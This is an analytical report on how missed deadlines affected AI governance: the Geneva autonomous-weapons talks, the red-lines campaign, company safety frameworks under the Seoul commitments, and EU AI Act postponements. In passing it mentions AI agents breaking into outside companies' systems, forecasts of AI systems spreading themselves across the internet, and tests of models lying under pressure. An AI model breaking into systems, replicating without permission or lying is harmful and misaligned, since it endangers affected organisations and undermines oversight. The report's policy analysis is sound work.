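The growth in support is also hard to attribute to the deadline. Ninety states had declared support for a binding instrument by July 2023, before the deadline could have influenced them, and a war in which both sides were developing more autonomous drones gave other states a reason to join them. Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser, told Løvold that states preparing draft mandates were responding to the joint appeal. The ICRC was one of the parties to that appeal, so his account is useful but not impartial.

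The deadline's clearest effect was modest. It let critics show, as early as 2023, that the official timetable could not produce a treaty in time. It may also have made open-ended talks harder to defend. Egypt asked in October for negotiations "within a fixed, determined timeframe", and even the weakened decision ends in 2028, three years earlier than the United States had proposed. But governments often ask for time limits in negotiations, so these requests might have come without the deadline.

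States set the 2028 date themselves, unlike Guterres's date, so missing it would break their own promise. But they promised so little that a vague, optional text would be enough to keep it.

### The miss and the consensus rule

The consensus rule is enough to explain the failure in November 2026, since the parties had also declined to open negotiations in 2021, when there was no deadline, and in 2023, when the deadline was three years away. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules throughout.

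The new mandate is slightly stronger than the previous one, so the miss does not appear to have weakened the commitment that followed. In 2021 states agreed to continue discussions, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. All three decisions left the instrument's legal force open. On the measures for later commitments, ambition rose a little, participation stayed the same, and precision remained poor. Compliance will be unknown until 2028.

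This comparison cannot rule out damage, because the mandate might have been even stronger if the deadline had been met. The final hours suggest it would not have been, since the treaty's supporters arrived with more backing than before and retreated because of a veto. Nobody reported that they had lost faith in deadlines. Two weeks is also too short to see whether ministries will send fewer delegates or more junior ones.

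Damage to the convention itself seems more likely. Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in it. Pakistan told the conference that the decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Both were talking about whether the parties could launch negotiations, and could have given the same warning without Guterres's deadline, so a failed conference can discredit a forum without making later deadlines less credible.

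### Moving the talks elsewhere

Within hours, campaigners called for leaving the Geneva talks. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) carried the subtitle "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold drew the same conclusion. The seven states that proposed a treaty, however, have meanwhile accepted a mandate to work in Geneva for two more years, which gives them a reason to wait.

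The General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it decides by majority. In 2023, Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, described its resolutions as another avenue for states frustrated in Geneva, according to the Arms Control Association. Opponents resisted this too, and UN records of the debate on that year's resolution show one delegation calling it unacceptable to dilute the work of the Geneva experts. Three years later, the Assembly still used its majority to ask the Geneva convention to negotiate rather than start its own negotiations.

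A treaty outside the convention could be stricter and quicker to finish, but the main producers of the weapons could ignore it. Coalitions of smaller states and campaigners accepted this when they produced the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 without the largest military powers. If the missed 2026 deadline eventually pushes governments towards such a treaty, the next commitment will be more ambitious but have fewer participants.

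### The call for AI red lines

On 22 September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. These red lines were to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, fifteen months later.

That text would be hard to complete in fifteen months, and the campaign left most of it unwritten. It gave examples, such as bans on AI controlling nuclear launches and on systems that copy themselves without human permission, but did not endorse any particular list. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the campaign, describes the aim as a "political agreement", which suggests something looser than a treaty.

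The same post argues that developers should have to show before release that a system will not cross a red line, but that they probably cannot do this for many current language models, which is a technical obstacle to enforcement. Governments could still agree on the prohibitions by a given date, but verifying compliance depends on research that may take longer.

The sponsors of the 2026 deadline argue that delay would leave less technical and political room to act while the risk of cross-border harm rises. They cite forecasts that AI systems could become able to spread by themselves across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. They also cite developers' own ratings, ranging from medium to high, of how much their models could help someone make biological weapons.

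These are good reasons for haste, and the median forecast gives some reason to finish before 2027, but they do not show that governments could finish in time. The campaign cites past treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, some negotiated during the Cold War, as evidence that agreement is possible. It does not say how long those negotiations took, which is what matters for judging whether the deadline is realistic.

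As intermediate steps, the campaign also suggested that states endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, then agree on a clearer set at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. The organisers report a workshop in Delhi for the India summit, but no endorsement of red lines by the governments attending.

The call's other results are mostly about participation. It had more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations at its launch, and later more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations. The organisers say they have engaged diplomats from over twenty countries. They also say that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, came up independently at every workshop. This agreement is encouraging, though the workshops shared organisers and probably attracted people who already favoured red lines.

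On 5 December 2026, the 31 December deadline was still 26 days away, but governments did not appear close to an agreement. No framework existed on 23 November, when Guterres asked in Barbados for one within the next year. The September call by 21 countries and the European Union for mandatory testing has some of the right content, but it only requests rules. An agreement with enforcement by 31 December is very unlikely, but the organisers also suggested a joint statement opening negotiations, which would need only a few willing governments.

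The Geneva talks are a discouraging precedent because autonomous weapons are one of the campaign's own examples of a red line. After more than a decade of discussion, two powerful objectors prevented negotiations that 163 states supported. A red lines agreement among willing states would avoid the veto. But the most capable AI systems come from companies in the United States and China, so an agreement without both countries would cover few of the developers it was meant to restrain.

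### Two other treaties that missed their dates

Governments have missed their own treaty deadlines, with different results. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in time for their annual assembly in May 2024. They missed that deadline, largely because rich and poor countries disagreed about sharing vaccines and technology, and gave themselves up to another year. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries were in favor, none opposed and 11 abstained.

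Governments succeeded partly by leaving the hardest question, what countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens should receive in return, to an annex due in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex, and sixty must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The one-year delay therefore applies only to the main text, and a working treaty takes longer.

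Negotiations on a plastic pollution treaty have gone worse. In March 2022 governments at the UN Environment Assembly agreed to negotiate one and aimed to finish by the end of 2024. Talks in South Korea ended that December without an agreed text, and another round failed in Geneva in August 2025. Many countries want to limit how much plastic the world produces, while oil producers want the treaty to focus on waste. Governments still had no agreed text when they met in February 2026 to elect a new chair.

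| | Pandemic Agreement | Plastics treaty | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the date | Governments | Governments | UN secretary-general |
| Original date | May 2024 | End of 2024 | 2026 |
| Can a majority adopt the text? | Yes, two thirds | Disputed, so consensus in practice | No |
| Result | Adopted May 2025, with an annex unfinished | No agreed text | Instrument due by 2028, legal force undecided |

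In both cases governments kept negotiating after they missed the deadline. The difference in results fits the view that the decision rule matters more than the missed deadline, since opponents of the pandemic text knew that others could outvote them. But the pandemic agreement is only one success, and it had other advantages. Governments had just lived through a pandemic, no large industry depended on pandemics, and the United States, which might have objected to the final text, had withdrawn from the talks. An AI treaty is closer to the plastics case, because some of the states whose agreement it needs most have profitable industries to protect.

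## AI companies and the February 2025 deadline for safety frameworks

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 could keep their main promise without anyone else's vote. Each had until the AI summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 to publish a framework explaining how it would handle severe risks. Four more companies joined three days before the summit (MLex, 2025): the chipmaker Nvidia, the US coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

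These twenty companies are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether missed deadlines weaken AI commitments, because they made the same promise with the same deadline and some of them missed it. The experiment is far from perfect because companies did not miss the deadline at random, and the group is so small that one or two companies can change any comparison.

The promise was demanding as written. In the text AGORA preserves, each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The text made no exception for a company whose competitors were less careful, though companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

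### Who met the date

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, keeps a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the list included twelve, one of them a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI. The table compares that list with each company's latest known position. For most companies, the position comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which dates from December 2025, and for seven it comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

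| Companies | Position in March 2025 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published, with first versions before the Seoul summit | Updated, with weaker pledges to pause (June 2026) |
| Meta | Published | Updated, with a weaker pledge to pause (June 2026) |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Published | Still published (December 2025) |
| Magic, Nvidia (joined February 2025) | Published | Still published (December 2025) |
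| xAI | Draft only | Finished in August 2025, then revised |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | No framework for severe risks (December 2025) |
| Samsung | Framework for AI on its devices | No framework for severe risks (December 2025) |
| Mistral, Zhipu | Nothing | Nothing (June 2026) |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Nothing (December 2025) |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined February 2025) | Nothing | Nothing (December 2025) |

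Of the sixteen original signatories, nine had finished frameworks by March 2025, xAI had a draft, and six had nothing that dealt with severe risks. Two of the four companies that joined later had published frameworks.

The February 2025 deadline probably led more companies to publish frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. All twelve were on METR's March list, so at least seven companies published in the first three months of the year. No new company published in the next nine months. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* includes a copy of METR's list, which dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February. Without a deadline, some companies might still have copied Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but probably not so many at once.

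The pressure to publish seems to have gone once the deadline passed. Of the nine companies without a finished framework in March, only xAI is known to have produced one since. A few outsiders were watching, but their attention did not change what the other eight did. Most of the climate targets that companies dropped did not have even that much scrutiny.

The type of company was a better predictor of publication than the promise to publish. All six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with three of the other ten original signatories. If the nine publishers had been picked at random, all six members would have been among them only about 1 per cent of the time. None of the three Chinese signatories had published by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese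 developers that never signed, had not published either. Signing therefore seems to have made no difference in China.

### What the frameworks were worth

The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors technology companies, graded what the original sixteen companies had published. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) said that ten had not fulfilled the whole promise, including Meta, which had published on time. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. The group thought every company's risk thresholds were vague.

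Those grades reflect a campaign group's opinion of how strict a framework should be. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also gave the twelve frameworks low marks in a more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which used 65 weighted criteria. Their organisation, SaferAI, also works to make companies manage AI risks better, so neither assessment comes from a disinterested party.

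If a company can meet a deadline with a weak document, meeting it is little evidence of how serious the company is, but missing it should be stronger evidence because the target is easy. Mistral and Zhipu had nine months and enough staff to write a few pages about risk.

### xAI's missed dates

xAI published its draft at the time of the Paris summit and gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish it. The Midas Project noticed when that date passed too, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported three days later. Wiggers places the draft at the Seoul summit, as does Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, but that summit had taken place nine months before the draft appeared.

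In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report and before finishing its framework, according to Fortune (2025). xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and more than six months after the deadline it had agreed to in Seoul.

The late version of xAI's framework was unusually precise. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second threshold was not ambitious, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time.

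xAI's record on the legal deadlines that followed looks better. California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it from 1 January 2026. Two days before that date, xAI (2025) issued a renamed version of its framework that it said complied with the law. Another version, effective 30 June 2026, follows the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Its passages on weapons and loss of control no longer include the two numerical limits (xAI, 2026). They instead mention benchmarks that the company "may" use and tiers of risk, which the EU code calls for.

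xAI missed two voluntary deadlines but updated its framework in time for a legal one. This is only one company, but its history suggests that missing voluntary deadlines is a weak predictor of whether a company will obey a law. It also shows why compliance and precision need separate scores, because xAI became more punctual while its documents lost their clearest limits.

Several non-profits, including The Midas Project, later criticized xAI's safety record in a letter while SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public. They argued that the record could complicate investors' view of the combined company, WIRED reported. The letter concerned the record in general, so it is not evidence that the missed dates alone harmed xAI.

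### Promises without a date

The 2023 White House commitments had no deadline, and the companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The study by Wang and colleagues therefore allows a comparison between dated and undated promises. Its indicators take their wording from the commitments, and the team used an AI search tool to find company documents it had overlooked.

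Scores differed widely between commitments. On six of the eight, at least one company got full marks, but the average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. The commitments also changed between signings. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful than any in the industry at the time, so a company that stayed behind its rivals had almost no obligations. By September they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

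The scores from 2023 and 2024 predicted well which companies would meet the Seoul deadline in 2025. The six highest scorers all published frameworks, while IBM and Inflection, two of the weaker performers on model weights, had none. A company's earlier conduct therefore seems to explain much of who met the deadline, as expected given the selection problem. Any later difference between the companies that met it and those that missed it may also come from their earlier conduct.

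Meeting the deadline did not guarantee good conduct either. By April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. xAI, which had missed the deadline, did much the same with Grok 4 three months later.

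### A date abandoned early

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a harder deadline than any in the Seoul commitments. It formed a team to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had come second to new products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere in the company but gave no new date.

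OpenAI has not missed its four-year deadline, which falls in July 2027. Its case is closer to that of the companies that dropped their climate targets while they were behind. The Bank of Japan, by contrast, kept the part of its promise that it controlled but failed on the outcome. OpenAI controlled the team and its computing power, but the team was gone within a year, so observers could judge how serious the company was about the goal before 2027.

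Days after the closure, OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. It had no trouble meeting them because it had already published its first framework in December 2023. Abandoning one deadline evidently did not stop the company from accepting an easier one, or the governments in Seoul from welcoming its signature. No one has published evidence on whether researchers inside OpenAI believed its next internal target.

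### The retreat of 2026

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to dangerous thresholds. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had earlier committed to pausing whatever others did. The third version of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do.

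The index comes from a campaign group that wants much stricter limits on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the index's panel includes several prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, which got a failing grade, replied that the method penalised companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution. The change in the pause pledges is easier to verify, since anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new.

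The pledges to pause depended on models reaching certain capabilities, not on dates, so weakening one does not count as missing a deadline. If a company removes such a condition before its models meet it, no one can show that the company broke the pledge.

All four companies that weakened their commitments had met the February 2025 deadline. If missing a deadline weakened a company's later promises, the companies that missed this one should have retreated most, but Mistral and Zhipu, which missed it, had no framework to weaken. Missed deadlines could have contributed only indirectly, by letting the four companies point to rivals that had published nothing.

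#### Competition, law and politics

Competition explains the retreat better, partly because the companies wrote it into their policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, as one of the index's reviewers noted. Google DeepMind had already warned in its February 2025 framework that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google published that warning to meet the Seoul deadline, so it cannot have been a reaction to other companies missing it. Some of the most important rivals, such as DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments.

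The companies support a general pause on the same condition. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. Donor and recipient governments similarly kept renewing school enrolment goals while each side waited for the other.

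Legal requirements may have weakened the frameworks in some ways and strengthened them in others. California now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so an absolute promise to pause could become a legal duty, which gives company lawyers a reason to soften it. This explanation is weaker for Anthropic, which wrote a separate document for the California and EU rules and could have left its voluntary policy as strict as before. As legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published frameworks that were more detailed and covered more, but the frameworks lost their firmest commitment.

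Politics probably made the retreat easier. The Biden administration had secured the 2023 commitments, and its successor prefers companies to regulate themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress has not agreed on any. A company that weakened its pledge to pause therefore had little reason to fear a new federal law in response. There is no direct evidence that any company reasoned this way, whereas the clauses about competitors are published.

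### What the companies signed next

Companies went on making promises after the Seoul deadline. In the last four months of 2026 they signed at least three sets.

| | White House Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | November 2026 | December 2026 |
| Content | Independent audits and internal controls | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | Ten principles for responsible development |
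| Signatories of the Seoul text | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and possibly others |

The new promises are voluntary, like the Seoul text. Trump called the first "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the red lines campaign, said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that the principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. The new promises look less precise than the Seoul text, which asked for thresholds and gave a date for publishing them.

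Companies that met the Seoul deadline were more likely to sign again. At least seven of the eleven that had finished frameworks by March 2025 joined one of the three new agreements, compared with at least two of the other nine. If signing again were unrelated to meeting the deadline, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

That is weak evidence that a miss reduces participation, because other differences between the groups could easily account for it. The seven include the largest American developers, which the White House would have invited whatever their record. Most of the nine build less advanced models or are based in China, the United Arab Emirates or South Korea, far from the governments that organised the new promises. There are too few companies of similar size and nationality to make a better comparison.

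xAI and Mistral both missed the deadline and later signed new commitments. Their cases are more informative about governments than about companies. The White House accepted xAI's new commitment a year after the company published its framework late. France hosted the summit that marked the deadline for the Seoul commitments, and 21 months later President Emmanuel Macron accepted a new safety promise from Mistral, a French company that still had not kept its Seoul commitment as of June 2026.

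## Postponed deadlines in the EU AI Act

Mistral could miss the February 2025 deadline without penalty because nobody had the power to enforce it. The EU's AI Act backs its duties with fines, and only lawmakers can change when those duties begin. But companies cannot comply until public bodies finish some of the groundwork. When those bodies were late, lawmakers postponed the most demanding duties for every company, including any that were ready.

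The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. It also regulates high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan.

The table shows the main dates. Most come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The count of national authorities comes from the Future of Life Institute.

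| Original date | What was due | What happened | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices | Began on time | None needed |
| April 2025 | Technical standards for high-risk systems | Missed, and missed again in August 2025; first standard out in October 2026 | End of 2026 for the rest |
| May 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose models | Appeared on 10 July 2025 | None |
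| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Began on time | None needed |
| August 2025 | National authorities | 9 of 27 countries had named both kinds by June 2026 | None |
| February 2026 | Guidance on which systems are high-risk | Draft appeared on 19 May 2026 | End of 2026 |
| August 2026 | Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Began on time | None needed |
| August 2026 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Postponed in July 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
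| August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed in July 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

### How late standards led to a later law

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. A developer has to limit bias, for example, but needs to know which tests would satisfy a regulator. Harmonised standards are technical documents that answer such questions. If a developer follows them, regulators presume that it complies with the matching parts of the law. Without them, the developer has to rely on its own interpretation of the law, which a regulator may reject.

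In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. That would have given companies about 16 months to prepare before August 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and also the extended deadline of August 2025, which the Commission set that June.

National governments were late as well. Each had to name one authority to check companies' AI systems and another to approve the organisations that certify those systems. A week before the August 2025 deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an academic study. Germany was among those that missed it (Kroet, 2025). More than ten months later, the Future of Life Institute counted six countries that had not named any authority.

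The Commission then missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, eleven weeks before the rules were due to begin. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a blog run by a compliance vendor. Had the rules begun on schedule, some companies would have had to comply before they knew for certain whether the rules applied to them.

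By the time the Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, companies had spent months urging it to "stop the clock". Commission officials had promised that summer to keep to the timetable. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that EU lawmakers questioned how far large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which followed months of US pressure for looser rules. The missing standards were a real obstacle, but they also gave people who disliked the law a respectable reason to delay it, and it is hard to tell how much the obstacle and the opposition each contributed.

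The Commission proposed starting the rules for listed uses six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than December 2027, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For regulated products, the wait after confirmation would have been twelve months. This resembled the Bank of Japan's move from a date to a condition, except that the Commission, which had been late with its own guidance, would have decided when the condition was met.

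Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. According to *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, negotiations nearly collapsed in late April 2026 before Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the member states on 29 June. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have begun to apply to companies. Some governments had considered a retroactive fix in case the law came too late.

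### What the delay changed besides the dates

The delay permanently exempts some systems from the rules. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules begin does not have to comply unless its developer significantly changes the design. The European Union clarified that once a developer has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model under the old conditions. The original Act also exempted existing systems, but the cut-off for listed uses has moved from August 2026 to December 2027, so products launched in those 16 months can now qualify. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet the high-risk rules if it did not significantly change the design.

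The exemption's effect depends on how often developers redesign their systems. AI products change quickly, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 even if they are not redesigned.

The amending law also changed what companies must do. Since February 2025 they had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a product's AI is high-risk, and moved machinery to a separate set of rules. But they also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to inspect and fine.

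A later commitment can be judged on participation, ambition, precision and compliance. Participation is unchanged because the law still covers the same 27 countries. Ambition fell in some parts of the law and rose in others. The law is at least as precise as before, since lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal for a movable start date. Compliance can't be judged until the end of 2027.

### Did the delay rescue the law or teach firms to wait?

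Supporters of the delay argued that the original date would have forced companies to follow rules that had not been fully explained. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the standards were "not ready" and that companies needed legal certainty. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked officials to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

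The cost argument is strong for small developers, who can't easily pay lawyers to guess what a standard will require, but it is a weaker reason to delay everything. Lawmakers could have kept the date for duties that companies can meet without standards, such as keeping records of how a system works, and postponed only the rest.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, objected that the proposal created more uncertainty because for months companies could not know whether it would pass or which deadlines would apply. She also thought it undermined confidence in the Act by suggesting that the Commission cared more about amending the law than about meeting its own obligations under it.

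People who think the Act is too strict also criticized the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. If so, the same companies will repeat their complaints as December 2027 approaches.

The Commission's change of mind may have done more damage than the late standards. Anyone could see that the standards were late, and even a committed regulator might have struggled without them. But companies that had believed the Commission's assurances in the summer of 2025 and spent money accordingly learned that autumn that they could not rely on the dates it gave. Brazilian forecasters reacted similarly in 2011, when a surprise rate cut did more harm than months of above-target inflation.

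#### When waiting pays

A simple rule shows how one postponement could lead companies to gamble on another. Let S be what a company saves by waiting if lawmakers move the date again, and L what it loses by being unprepared if they don't. Waiting pays if the chance of another delay is greater than:

L ÷ (L + S)

Suppose a company that waits for the standards would save 50,000 euros by avoiding work it might have to redo if the deadline is postponed again, but would lose 150,000 euros in fines and rushed work if the deadline holds. It should wait only if it thinks another postponement is more than 75 per cent likely. If it also thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, its expected loss if the deadline holds falls to 75,000 euros, and the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

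A country that is late in naming its regulator can weaken a deadline even if every company expects the deadline to hold, because developers there have less to fear from being unprepared.

#### Evidence that firms slowed down

There seems to be no survey or compliance data on how firms reacted. The best evidence is a January 2026 report, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026), written when the delay was still a proposal. Bertuzzi reported that the proposal was already slowing companies' investment in compliance and unsettling people who had begun careers in AI governance. Experts also told him that companies might be better off preparing anyway, because early movers gain an advantage.

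If companies did slow down, they correctly guessed that the date would move. They did not necessarily expect a second delay, since a company might have stopped work in January and restarted in August with a firm date to plan for.

Customers may keep some pressure on AI suppliers despite the delay. In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma argues that large companies will keep asking their AI suppliers for evidence of good practice whatever the legal deadline. This is a company founder's opinion, but researchers could check whether such questionnaires became shorter or rarer after the delay. A better test would be to survey the same firms each year about how much they spend on compliance and how likely they think another postponement is.

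Officials are preparing for the new date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. But only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed rules begin, to publish guidance on how developers should monitor their systems after sale. If it misses that date, companies will have the same argument for delay that succeeded in 2026.

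### Colorado's postponement

Colorado had already postponed its own AI law. In 2024 its legislature adopted rules against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 lawmakers met in a special session, failed to agree on how to rewrite the rules, and moved the date to 30 June 2026. The delay gave the law's opponents another regular session to seek changes to its content. In both places, postponement reopened the question of what the law should require, whereas a late safety framework leaves the original promise unchanged.

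### Why the dates for general-purpose models held

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

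These dates did not depend on standards bodies or on 27 governments. The code of practice, which helps developers show that they meet their duties, came out about ten weeks late but still three weeks before those duties began. The Act also left a year between the start of the duties and the first possible fines, so companies had time to adjust without a postponement. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models and had told developers to use the code instead. For high-risk systems, both the standards and the alternatives to them were late.

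There may also be a political explanation. Far fewer companies develop general-purpose models than build or use high-risk systems, so fewer had reason to ask for a delay. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, would have made a delay hard to defend.

The enforcement powers took effect on time, which required only that lawmakers leave the date unchanged. Using them is harder because it takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, critics were complaining about the pace and funding of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

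The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, including evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted officials to be able to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties still rely on companies' own declarations.

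## How to set a date so that a miss does less damage

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time partly because they did not depend on standards bodies or 27 national governments. Anyone who sets a date for an AI commitment makes similar choices, such as who has to meet it and what happens if they don't, and these affect how much damage a miss does. Nobody has tested these choices on AI commitments, so the case for each rests on the mechanisms and on precedents from other fields.

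### Who owns the date

A date has an owner if a named party has agreed to meet it. If nobody has agreed, as with Guterres's 2026 date for a weapons treaty, a miss breaks no promise and nobody has to explain it. Owners who choose their own dates may choose easy ones, although governments have missed education benchmarks that they set for themselves.

In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, sets the inflation target and the Bank of England has to meet it, so the Bank cannot pick an easy target. The Bank's governor must personally answer for a miss. The host of an AI summit could likewise propose a date for a safety commitment, and each company could accept it in writing and name the executive responsible for meeting it.

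But whoever sets a target can also change it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a House of Lords committee that governments had made important changes to the instructions they give the Bank with little public discussion. The committee's 2023 report recommended that ministers publish each year's instructions in draft. A summit host that wanted to move a date could likewise publish the proposed change in draft, so companies that had prepared for the old date could object.

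### What the party controls and what outsiders can check

A party should put its firmest dates on steps it can complete alone. Serious parties seldom miss such steps, so a miss is strong evidence that a party isn't serious, and a party that cares about its reputation has much to gain by finishing on time. But it may complete every step without achieving its goal, as when the Bank of Japan expanded the money supply on schedule but prices barely rose.

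Even when a party controls whether it meets a deadline, others need to be able to see what it did. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superintelligence alignment team would have been better if the company had published how much it provided each quarter, though it might have resisted because competitors would have seen the figures too.

It also matters who does the checking. The Bank of England's evaluation office is part of the Bank. Jagjit Chadha, an economist, told the Lords committee that people who keep marking their own homework may find their marks rising over time. The committee wanted Parliament to review the Bank's performance every five years. Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* warned that a separate official body giving a running assessment of the Bank's forecasts would cause confusion. That objection is weaker for AI companies, because an outside inspector would check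 whether they had done what they promised and would not need to publish rival forecasts.

### Explaining a miss in public

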